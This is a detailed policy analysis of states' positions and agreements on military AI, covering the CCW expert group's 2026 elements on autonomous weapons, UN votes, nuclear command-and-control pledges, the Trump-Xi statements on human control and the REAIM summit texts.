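South Korea has helped write several of the international texts on military AI. It drafted the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject with the Netherlands, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*, and it hosted the second REAIM summit that year. In its 2025 reply, it said that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. If South Korea agreed, an inspector could test whether personnel can do this by asking an operator to explain a particular output.

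South Korea nevertheless considers it "premature" to create binding rules on military AI before states share an understanding of what responsible use means. Russia also calls such rules premature, but it rejects the idea of "responsible" AI altogether, while South Korea is trying to get states to agree on what it means. In 2024, South Korea set up a defence committee on data and AI as its highest decision-making body on the subject. Outsiders can confirm that the committee exists, but this does not show whether it has ever stopped a project.

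Japan's defence ministry published a policy on the use of AI in July 2024. The first of its seven priority fields is detecting and identifying targets. The policy treats AI as support for human decisions and describes human involvement as essential, but Japan's summary for the UN does not specify when a person must be involved. To reduce risks such as bias and misuse, the ministry refers to civilian guidelines for business, which include fairness and privacy. These guidelines were written with customers and employees in mind, so they are a doubtful source of rules for choosing targets.

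Japan wants rules on autonomous weapons that "can command consensus" and that the major military powers will accept. This rules out an early prohibition as long as Russia or the United States objects. Japan also fears that criticizing particular AI technologies would discourage civilian innovation. It is more open to transparency, which it regards as a way to build confidence between states. It took a modest step in this direction by publishing its own policy.

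| State or body | Position on a treaty on autonomous weapons | Main commitment | Document | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Two-tier approach; members differ on legal form | No Defence Fund money for certain lethal weapons without possible human control | Regulation 2021/697 | Binding on the Fund; checkable with cooperation |
| Austria | For, with negotiations now | Humans must always control autonomous weapons | Statement of September 2026 | Political; control undefined |
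| France | Two-tier approach; open to negotiations | Humans exercise control over autonomous systems | Statement of September 2026 | Political; details left to experts |
| Germany | Two-tier approach; no call for negotiations in September 2026 | Set boundaries for a weapon's algorithm | UN reply of 2025 | Political; limits unspecified |
| Brazil | For, with negotiations now | Support for a binding protocol | Statement of September 2026 | Political; no rule for its own forces |
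| Pakistan | For | Support for a ban on operation without human control | UN reply of 2025 | Political; no rule for its own forces |
| India | Prefers longer expert talks | Evaluate defence AI against five principles | Framework of 2024 | National; testable if India sets standards |
| Israel | Against | Keep AI within a responsible human chain of command | UN reply of 2025; Political Declaration | Political; weaker than control of the weapon |
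| Türkiye | Usually grouped with opponents | NATO's six principles | NATO strategy | Political; shared with allies |
| South Korea | Shared understanding first | Personnel can explain and trace AI outputs | UN reply of 2025 | Political; checkable with cooperation |
| Japan | Only rules that can command consensus | AI supports human decisions | Defence ministry policy of 2024 | National; point of human involvement unspecified |

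## How far do states agree on human control over weapons?

On 4 September 2026 the parties to the CCW, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states need control and human judgement to use lethal autonomous weapons lawfully. They did not agree on how much control is enough, and just before the adoption Türkiye stated for the record that the text gives it no new obligations. Although the agreement commits them to little, it is the most that these governments have accepted together on the subject, and the drafts show fairly precisely the limits of what they would accept.

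### From eleven principles to a set of elements

The parties' first substantive agreement was the eleven guiding principles of 2019. Under these, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. People remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and the weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. States must determine, in line with their obligations, whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. They should consider safeguards against hacking, theft and proliferation, and assess risks while they design, develop, test and deploy a weapon. Under four further principles, states should avoid treating machines as human or hindering peaceful uses, discuss the subject in the CCW, and consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL.

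The remaining principle, which the group added in 2019, is the one most directly about control. Under it, interaction between humans and machines may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and should ensure that any use complies with international law. A state could satisfy this by testing a weapon thoroughly and then leaving it to operate alone.

By May 2023 the group had agreed that states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration and scope of its operations, and should train the people involved, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. An officer can set such limits before launch, which makes it possible to control a weapon even when nobody is watching it.

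Over the next three years the group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days to work on a set of elements. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The adopted wording is harder to establish than that of the drafts. The best evidence is what the chair and delegates said, which is recorded mostly in automatic transcripts such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). These transcripts are not official records and sometimes contain garbled phrases.

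| Provision in the drafts | Who sought to remove or soften it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of unlawful autonomous weapons | Delegations that rejected "shall" as treaty language | The chair removed it by 3 September |
| No use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | The United States, which had "technical concerns" | Missing from the adopted text, according to Brazil |
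| Fresh legal review after a weapon changes | The United States and, apparently, Russia | Left for future talks |
| Weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | The United States and Israel; Türkiye wanted a qualifier on "predictable" | "Explainable" went by 3 September and the other terms by the end |
| Take the elements into account in design and development | Russia | Removed |

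Human Rights Watch adds that the final version cut a reference to ethical considerations and narrowed the relevant law from all international law to international humanitarian law. Its criticism of Russia and the United States fits the transcripts, although Israel and Türkiye pushed for similar changes on several points. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed some fundamental changes at the last minute.

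### Which weapons the text covers

In December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems provisionally described these weapons using the familiar test of whether a weapon can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon still counted as autonomous if an operator had set the parameters of its target. Paragraph 25 of the group's September report keeps this approach. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood the paragraph before the report was adopted.

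The group defines these weapons by what they can do, and decided against defining them by their purpose or primary function. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself therefore still belongs in the category if its manufacturer sells it as a reconnaissance aircraft.

A weapon falls outside the category if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen its specific targets, or a specific group of targets such as a formation they have identified. It falls inside the category if they choose only a class of target, such as enemy radars, and the machine decides which radars to attack. US Directive 3000.09 draws almost the same line around semi-autonomous weapons, but its exemption from senior review depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do. Some weapons that are exempt under it might therefore count as autonomous in Geneva.

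Delegates also argued about timing. One version of the exclusion referred to the moment of engagement as well as the target, so a weapon would have counted as autonomous if its crew picked the target but let the machine choose when to fire. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that a human has already made the critical judgement once the target is fixed. The chair's final explanation did not mention timing.

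Paragraph 25 adds no law because it only gives a characterisation, but that characterisation is wider than the descriptions Russia and China had offered. Russia's definition excludes ordnance and any system with an operator involved, and China's criterion for autonomy requires the absence of human control throughout a task. Both governments can return to those definitions because the paragraph is without prejudice to future understandings.

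### Prohibitions that repeat the law

Paragraph 31 rules out the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use in accordance with IHL. The law already bars states from using any such weapon, so the paragraph only records that this rule covers autonomous weapons too.

Delegations spent a good part of 3 September on the opening words of paragraph 31. The draft read "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use", and Russia proposed "must not be used", which it called a matter of style, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Norway accepted that the two versions impose more or less the same duty. But Norway, Austria, Switzerland, Cuba, Panama and Peru wanted to keep the word "prohibited", because they hope for a treaty that separates prohibitions from regulations. Russia seems to have prevailed, since Türkiye listed paragraph 31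 the next day among those containing "must".

The missing rule on unpredictable effects is a greater loss. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, had called it essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In its view, IHL already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, so dropping the paragraph removes no legal obligation. But the paragraph stated the existing rule in the form that best fits AI, since a weapon that learns may aim very accurately and still be unlawful to use because its operators can't tell what it will aim at.

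The clause on manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer would have gone further than paragraph 31, which covers only use. In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", while the softer "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He therefore removed the clause and left it for possible negotiations. At least nine delegations regretted this or raised concerns. Germany said it still considered these issues an integral part of any future negotiation.

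Two other rules, both sought by the ICRC, would have changed the law more. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC argued that such weapons would be likely to attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and that police forces or criminals might acquire them. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, and an autonomous weapon may not detect the change. The December 2025 rolling text included the restriction to military objects, but the July draft contained neither that restriction nor a ban on weapons that target people.

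### Control and human judgement

The disputed wording changed during 2026. In March the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. The ICRC still described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control". By 3 September, "human" had been removed from before "control" in two key paragraphs, and a speaker from the University of Nottingham asked the group to restore it. Both the United States and Türkiye have since described the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment".

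In the new word order, only the judgement clearly has to be human. That suits Russia, whose papers allow an "upper-level control system" to intervene in place of an operator. It also suits the United States, which can accept "control" without accepting "human control" as a legal standard. The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which the control must be human too. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Stop Killer Robots told the group that the draft still recognised that human beings exercise control, and France said the adopted report reaffirmed this. Italy added that people may exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly", which would cover limits that an officer sets in advance.

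The drafts also listed measures for exercising control, including a responsible chain of command and the limits agreed in 2023. It is unclear how many of these remained in the report. When Türkiye spoke on 4 September, the text still had a sub-paragraph relating to autonomous functions and a mission's authorised parameters. A week later, France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the subjects missing from the report. Panama also regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying judgement and control.

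The status of the surviving measures is also open to dispute. Stop Killer Robots feared that states could choose which ones to follow. The 3 September draft had added "as feasible" to a paragraph on the factors people should consider when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference, and that a commander might call human monitoring unfeasible in intense fighting. The objection is serious because commanders are also most likely to hand decisions to machines in those conditions.

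The requirement of human control is the part of the report closest to new law, because IHL has no express rule on how far people must intervene in a weapon's operation. But the group tied control to compliance with the law. If control is only a means of complying, a state that believes its weapon complies can conclude that it had enough control. If control is a separate requirement, a weapon that hits only lawful targets could still be unacceptable because nobody was in charge of it. The report leaves this question open, and states probably could not have adopted it otherwise.

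Delegations also disagreed about which law human control should help uphold. In an earlier debate, according to the United Nations transcript, Panama argued that international humanitarian law is not the only branch of international law that applies in armed conflict. Human rights law generally allows lethal force only as a last resort, so a text that included it would have made autonomous weapons harder to justify, especially outside active fighting.

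### Reviews, tests and responsibility

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review new weapons, but the United States, Türkiye, Israel, India and Pakistan have not joined the protocol and are not bound by that duty. Türkiye rejected language taken from a treaty it had never joined, the United States wanted to delete the word "must", and India asked for a reference to "existing" obligations. The chair's solution was to have each state conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, so no state takes on a new duty to review.

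A rule on modified weapons would have been useful, because a software update can change how a weapon chooses targets. Even states that supported such a rule found it hard to draft. The United Kingdom pointed out that the draft would have had lawyers ask whether a modification complied with IHL, when they should ask whether the modified weapon can still comply. The United States told the preparatory meeting in September that the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications.

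The elements on testing and risk mostly describe what states "should" do. Few of these measures have an express basis in IHL, so a treaty that made them binding would add to the law. The argument over predictability shows why making them binding would be difficult. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Israel said it was unclear what standard "traceable" set. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability and that it would consider any qualifier. It also said there could be no accountability without traceable systems. Switzerland asked how a commander could comply with IHL without being able to predict a weapon's effects.

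Türkiye's point is a good reason to write "reasonably predictable", but it does not explain why the group removed the concept, particularly when its main defenders had offered to soften it. According to In den Bosch's account to the United Nations preparatory meeting, the remaining requirement is that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This keeps part of the idea of predictability but does not give engineers a property to measure.

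Some late changes weakened the text, including some the United States wanted, but an American proposal on bias strengthened it. The draft asked states to reduce bias "as feasible". Britain, Switzerland and Belgium preferred the older and stronger "as far as possible". The American delegate proposed dropping both qualifiers because the text already said "should", and the chair agreed.

States agreed most easily on human responsibility. On 3 September, a paragraph calling for a responsible chain of human command and control passed without comment, and the word "human" stayed in. Russia asked for a stronger sentence saying that neither responsibility nor accountability can be transferred to a machine. Both ideas come from the 2019 principles, so they add little to what states had already agreed, and they add nothing to the law that binds commanders.

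Governments were willing to say that somebody is always responsible, but less willing to promise each other a procedure for finding out who after something goes wrong. The 3 September draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for incidents. In den Bosch had already cut the references to investigating and reporting, to avoid interfering in internal matters, and Britain said the sentence now seemed to lack an object. Russia wanted to replace "must" with "are encouraged to". The United States preferred "need to" because it did not think the law currently imposes such a duty.

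### One text, several readings

Türkiye's statement is the fullest record of how a government can accept the elements while limiting their effect. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither create nor change legal obligations. It read every "must" as reflecting existing duties and applying to each state only to the extent of that state's own duties. Türkiye also denied that its acceptance made any of the rules customary law, which would bind it without a treaty.

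Türkiye understood the text to set no standard beyond existing IHL and not to require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. On its reading, weapons may perform autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. Türkiye also said that nothing in the report obliges a state to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, which protects the arms industry. It opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument, or even as a step towards one.

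Under these readings, states could apply different tests to the same attack. Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to search a square of five kilometres for two hours and attack any enemy radar it finds, with no radio link after launch. The drone is an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, because it selects which radars to attack. Türkiye could say that the officer exercised control by authorising the parameters. Russia could also say that the officer exercised control, since it leaves the forms and methods of control to each state. The United States would presumably ask whether the officer had good reason to expect a lawful attack, given what was known about the area and the drone.

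Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. The officer hardly seems to be in control in the ninetieth minute, when a civilian vehicle may have parked beside the radar and nobody can recall the drone. Germany also favours international rules, but its "framework of human control" relies on limits that people set beforehand. States that want new law would therefore have to agree among themselves on this case before they could reach an agreement with Russia.

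The US delegation warmly praised the agreed text, especially the characterisation, which it said had long eluded the group, and the paragraphs on "the necessity for control and human judgment" in upholding compliance with IHL. Its tone has clearly changed since March, when it resisted the vocabulary of control, but its position may not have changed, because the wording "in upholding compliance" is compatible with the American view that control serves the law and is not a separate legal requirement.

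China's position is less clear. It told the group on 3 September that it had made concessions and still had concerns about specific paragraphs, which it did not name. It then joined the consensus and welcomed the result. India said the elements "build upon and concretize" the eleven principles, which is probably the fairest short description. The parties had agreed in 2019 that humans are responsible, and by 2026 they had a shared description of the weapons and a partial list of ways to control them.

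### The votes in New York

The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025. The first passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The third, resolution 80/57, received 164 votes in favour, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against.

The majority in the UN General Assembly accepts more than the Geneva group does. Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that international human rights law applies in relation to these weapons, as well as international humanitarian law. It also calls on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots pointed out before the vote.

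Most of the states that voted for that sentence have not called for negotiations to begin. In September 2025, 42 states told the Geneva group that they were ready to start negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. A year later Human Rights Watch put the number in favour of negotiations at 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but even the full 76 is less than half the number of states that voted for resolution 80/57. It is unclear how the Assembly voted in the autumn of 2026.

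### What the Review Conference decided

The Geneva group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on the group's future work. When delegations discussed this in September, South Africa joined Austria in opposing another mandate limited to deliberation. South Africa said such a mandate would be hard to justify after more than a decade of talks. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Panama suggested that the group meet for at most five days if it was only going to repeat itself.

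The United States, by contrast, wanted a mandate lasting several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they carry out their IHL obligations, and called this exchange a confidence-building measure worth having for its own sake.

In November the conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It gave the group until 2028 and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Writing an instrument is a step forward from the previous mandate, which was to "further consider and formulate" a set of elements, as the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) restated it. The long timetable and open legal form are closer to what the United States and India wanted than to what Austria wanted.

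Russia had refused to accept the verb "negotiate", and keeping it out was its main success. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty, but decisions required consensus, so those states could not overrule Russia, Israel or the United States, which all opposed one.

The word "elaborate" in the Geneva group's new mandate does not rule out a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the Geneva group may spend part of its time until 2028 arguing over what kind of document to write.

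States that lose patience have other options, one of which Panama mentioned in September. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can convene a conference to consider an additional protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations would be enough to do this, but they could not make the United States or Russia accept the result. They could also write a treaty outside the CCW, though India, South Korea, Russia and even South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against that. Such a treaty could contain a much stricter rule on human control, but it would bind only the states that joined, which would probably not include the largest military powers.

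## What have the nuclear powers agreed about AI and the gravest decisions?

The CCW covers conventional weapons, so states have made their pledges about AI and nuclear weapons elsewhere. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. No government wants to be seen letting a machine decide whether to use them, so it is easy to promise that humans will make that decision. The harder issue is how far people must also control the warnings and advice that come before the decision and the orders that follow it.

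### A broad pledge and a narrow one

The United States, Britain and France made the broader pledge in 2022, in a joint paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep humans in control of more than the launch. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the UN restates the promise as "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader, and "executing" covers the orders that go out afterwards.

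The United States included the same clause in the first version of its Political Declaration, in February 2023, as something every state should do. The November version omitted the clause and contained no measures on nuclear weapons. The State Department may have dropped it to attract states that, like the Latin American critics of the REAIM Blueprint, dislike any text that seems to treat nuclear weapons as normal.

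The joint statement of October 2025 shows that the Trump administration has kept the American pledge, at least on paper, despite the deletion.

The United States and China made the narrower pledge on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is clearer than the three-power pledge, because a machine that could order a launch by itself would plainly break it. But it covers only the decision, so neither country promised anything in it about the software used to warn its leaders of an attack. China has not made the United States such a promise elsewhere either.

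India's position is similarly narrow. Its delegate said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). This is a statement of national policy, not a promise to another state.

Russia offered no such assurance when it discussed the subject in 2025. It argued that any commitment would be "speculative" because states had not agreed on what AI or human control means, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The terms are vague, but "a human decides whether to launch" is about as simple as a commitment on AI can be, and Russia could have made it without first agreeing on a definition of AI.

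### What happens before a leader decides

The difference between the two pledges matters because a nuclear decision is one step in a longer process. Under a suspected missile attack, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Satellites and radars detect something that could be a launch.
2. Software estimates what it is and where it is heading.
3. Officers judge whether the warning is credible and alert the leader.
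4. Advisers present the leader with options, perhaps drawn up with the help of software.
5. The leader decides.
6. Officers authenticate the order and send it to the crews, who launch.

The Biden-Xi sentence calls for human control only at the fifth step, so a state could automate the first four and still comply. The leader might then reach the fifth step with a few minutes left, one alarming assessment and no independent way to test it.

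This danger is older than AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. The decision to launch was not his to make, so a promise to keep humans in control of that decision alone would not have guaranteed that a person assessed the warning.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why somebody has to question the alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, and a real attack comes on one day in a million. Over a million days the system would raise about ten false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. A leader who had heard only that the system catches 99% of attacks could easily think an alarm was very likely to be real. An officer who knows that relations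 are calm, or that the satellite has been faulty all week, can correct that impression, but a machine that passes on a confident summary may not.

There are reasonable arguments against keeping AI out of these steps. India thinks AI could improve nuclear command systems, and better software might well filter out false alarms and give a leader more time. Switzerland warned against implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident, since other safeguards stand in between. These arguments support using AI carefully in warning systems. The three-power pledge allows this, though it calls for human control and involvement in the steps that inform a decision.

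The broader pledge has its own weak point, because each government decides which actions are "critical". A government that classes sorting radar data as routine can automate it without breaking the pledge, even though every later step depends on the result. "Involvement" could also mean only that an officer clicks to forward a report.

### The General Assembly's attempt in 2025

Mexico tried to extend the principle to every nuclear-armed state. After consultations that began in July 2025, it presented a draft resolution that created no new process and cost nothing. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The article describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December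 as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), covers much more than the launch decision. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear weapons' command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. The resolution's preamble refers to distorted information and less time to respond, the dangers in the first four steps above. It also mentions hallucinations, the false outputs that some AI systems produce with apparent confidence.

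The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other states voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine states that voted against. Six have nuclear weapons, and the other three are Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that none of the nuclear weapon states voted in favour.

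| State | Position on AI and nuclear use | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control over actions critical to informing and executing the decision; with China, over the decision itself | Against |
| United Kingdom | Human control over actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Against |
| France | The same as the United Kingdom | Against |
| China | With the United States, human control over the decision | Abstained |
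| Russia | Commitments are premature until states agree on terms | Against |
| India | Humans would take the decision | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Explained its votes on other nuclear drafts on 30 October 2025, but not on this one | Did not vote against |
| Israel | Explained its votes on other nuclear drafts, but not on this one | Against |
| North Korea | Explained its votes on other nuclear drafts, but not on this one | Against |

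France and Britain voted against a text whose preamble quotes their own pledge. They explained jointly with the United States that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. That concern explains wanting a better preamble more easily than it explains voting against the text. Japan, which also wanted more balance between risks and opportunities, abstained, and Australia, which shared the concern, voted in favour.

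The resolution asked for more than the three powers had promised. It applied to whole systems, without the qualifier "critical", and called for published policies. It would also have let states without nuclear weapons help set the terms. Mennesson and Harjani connect the votes to the nuclear states' reluctance to accept regulation of their weapons. That reluctance seems a likelier motive than the resolution's lack of a paragraph on benefits.

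Russia told the committee that such discussions belong primarily among states with nuclear weapons, and that separating AI from the wider balance between nuclear forces would be counterproductive. This position has some merit, since those states know how their systems work and would have to change them. But Russia called the whole subject premature and did not propose negotiations among only the nuclear states as an alternative to Mexico's text.

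India said that states had no common understanding of concepts in the draft and should not stigmatise a technology as a whole. Some supporters also criticised the text. Switzerland said that the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons or explain how the follow-up should work. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back".

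The votes are therefore poor evidence that nuclear states want machines to decide. Of those that opposed or abstained, six are known to have given a position, and four of the six had already said that humans would decide.

India said so when it explained its abstention, so Russia is the only one of the six that has not made such a statement. But the nuclear states declined to accept a wider duty, set by others, covering the systems used in the lead-up to the decision.

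Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 the UN Secretary-General urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. The General Assembly put the subject on its provisional agenda for autumn 2026. It is unclear whether a second resolution followed, or whether the 2026 review of the NPT added anything to the pledges of 2022 and 2024.

### From the White House to Shenzhen

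Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026 and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The US also announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. According to China's account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi spoke of continuing such a dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

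The channel is for AI incidents, but it is unclear whether it covers military ones. If it does, it could be more useful than another principle, because an official could explain within minutes that a drone had malfunctioned and nobody had ordered an attack.

In the talks, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They were split in the same way when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

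The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in a television interview that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

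| Wording | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | A machine taking any military decision, even a small one, with nobody involved | Any machine decision in which a person had some part |
| Bessent: "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | A machine carrying out a large strike by itself | Autonomous weapons in smaller attacks |
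| Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | A machine starting a large operation | Machines choosing the targets once a person has started it |
| China: AI "always under human control" | AI that people cannot direct or stop, military or civilian | Whatever a government is willing to call control |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Taken literally, the term would exclude nearly every system that armed forces use today, such as programs that recognise tanks. Bessent presumably meant AI in general, but the distinction would matter in a treaty.

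Each of his three sentences is also narrower than the one before. The first covers "any" decision, the other two cover only "major" ones, and the last applies only to the moment of launch. Nobody has said what makes an action major. Reuters's summary widened the claim again, to military decisions that "use" AI. That includes a decision an officer makes after consulting a program, which involves a human by definition.

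"Involved" is the weakest word in the American version, because an officer who switches a weapon on in the morning is involved in what it does that afternoon. If that level of involvement is enough, the agreement requires nothing beyond existing US policy, under which people already set an autonomous weapon's limits. If someone must take part in each decision, the agreement contradicts Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons. Bessent announced no change to the directive.

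Human control is a stricter standard than human involvement, and "always" makes it stricter still. A drone that hunts radars for two hours with no radio link would probably satisfy Bessent's last two sentences, because using one drone is unlikely to count as a major operation, but it would be hard to describe as always under human control. However, China has never defined the phrase, and its account applied it to AI in general, without the promise about military decisions that Bessent described.

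China's wording was not new, either. It had appeared in China's account of the September talks, and the country's disarmament ambassador had said much the same about weapons in June. Xi could have repeated it in Shenzhen without agreeing to anything. The two accounts make it likely that the leaders discussed human control of AI, and they are compatible with a real understanding on military use, but they do not show that both sides accepted the same one. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards without identifying them. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

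For nuclear weapons, Shenzhen adds little to what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. All four wordings cover a nuclear launch, because it is a major military action. But Bessent's "involved" is weaker than the earlier "human control over the decision", since a president who approved a machine's recommendation in thirty seconds would count as involved. None of the wordings specifically addresses the warning data behind that recommendation.

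The older sentence is also better documented. The Assembly quoted it a year later as an affirmation by both countries, whereas the Shenzhen understanding rests on one American official's description. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish one of these wordings.

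## What do states agree on for military AI other than weapons?

Much military software neither fires weapons nor transmits nuclear orders. The CCW's work on autonomous weapons doesn't cover this software, even when it proposes targets to an officer, as long as people make the choice. Governments have discussed such software mainly at the REAIM summits and in the UN General Assembly. They agree more on how to prepare a system and its users than on how far an officer may rely on the system.

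States differ in what they mean by "military". Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that some countries' armed forces also fight organised crime, guard borders and deliver medical supplies, while others keep to combat. International humanitarian law (IHL) regulates armed conflict, so a promise to follow it would not help a traveller whom an army's software wrongly flags at a border post, but human rights law could. The summit texts of 2024 and 2026 mention human rights law alongside IHL, whereas the 2023 text refers only to international legal obligations in general.

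### Three summits, three texts

The REAIM summits have produced three documents, none of them legally binding: the Call to Action in The Hague (REAIM, 2023), the Blueprint for Action in Seoul (REAIM, 2024), and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. States, companies, universities and campaign groups can support them, and much of the wording is an invitation to all of these groups at once.

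| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | Keep discussing rigorous test protocols | Put test requirements into procurement; tie each system to the uses it was tested for |
| Training | Users should sufficiently understand AI and its limits | Personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace outputs | Train operators and their commanders, with a structured phase before operational use |
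| Bias | Users should understand possible bias in data | Set up safeguards to reduce risks from bias | Recognise bias as a challenge that better assurance can address |
| Data | Handle data lawfully; set up quality controls from early design | Discuss data governance further | Protect data from theft, poisoning and manipulation |
| Accountability | Work to ensure that humans remain responsible | Responsibility can never pass to machines | Keep audit trails, report incidents and set clear chains of command |
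| Decision support | Keep human oversight, bearing in mind limits of time and capacity | Give combat decision-support systems particular attention | Such systems should support human judgement, not replace it |
| Legal review | No clause | Encourage effective procedures | Conduct reviews, consistent with existing obligations |
| National oversight | Develop national frameworks and principles | Establish national strategies, policies and, as appropriate, laws | Appoint a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer |
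| Sharing information | Exchange good practices and lessons | Exchange information on good practices and lessons | Share policies, oversight arrangements and review methods, "where consistent with national security" |
| Nuclear weapons | No clause | Keep humans in control of all critical actions | No clause |

The 2023 text makes no commitment on testing. It only notes the risk of adopting AI too early and the risk of adopting it too late and losing a military advantage. The 2026 text calls for testing requirements in procurement rules and for each system to be linked to the uses for which it has passed tests. Suppose a navy has tested an image-recognition program on ships at sea, and the army wants to use it to find lorries in a town. The first two texts would not clearly prevent this. Under the 2026 text, the program would need new tests because finding lorries is a new use. The 2026 text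 also acknowledges that this approach is limited because AI may improve faster than the methods for testing it.

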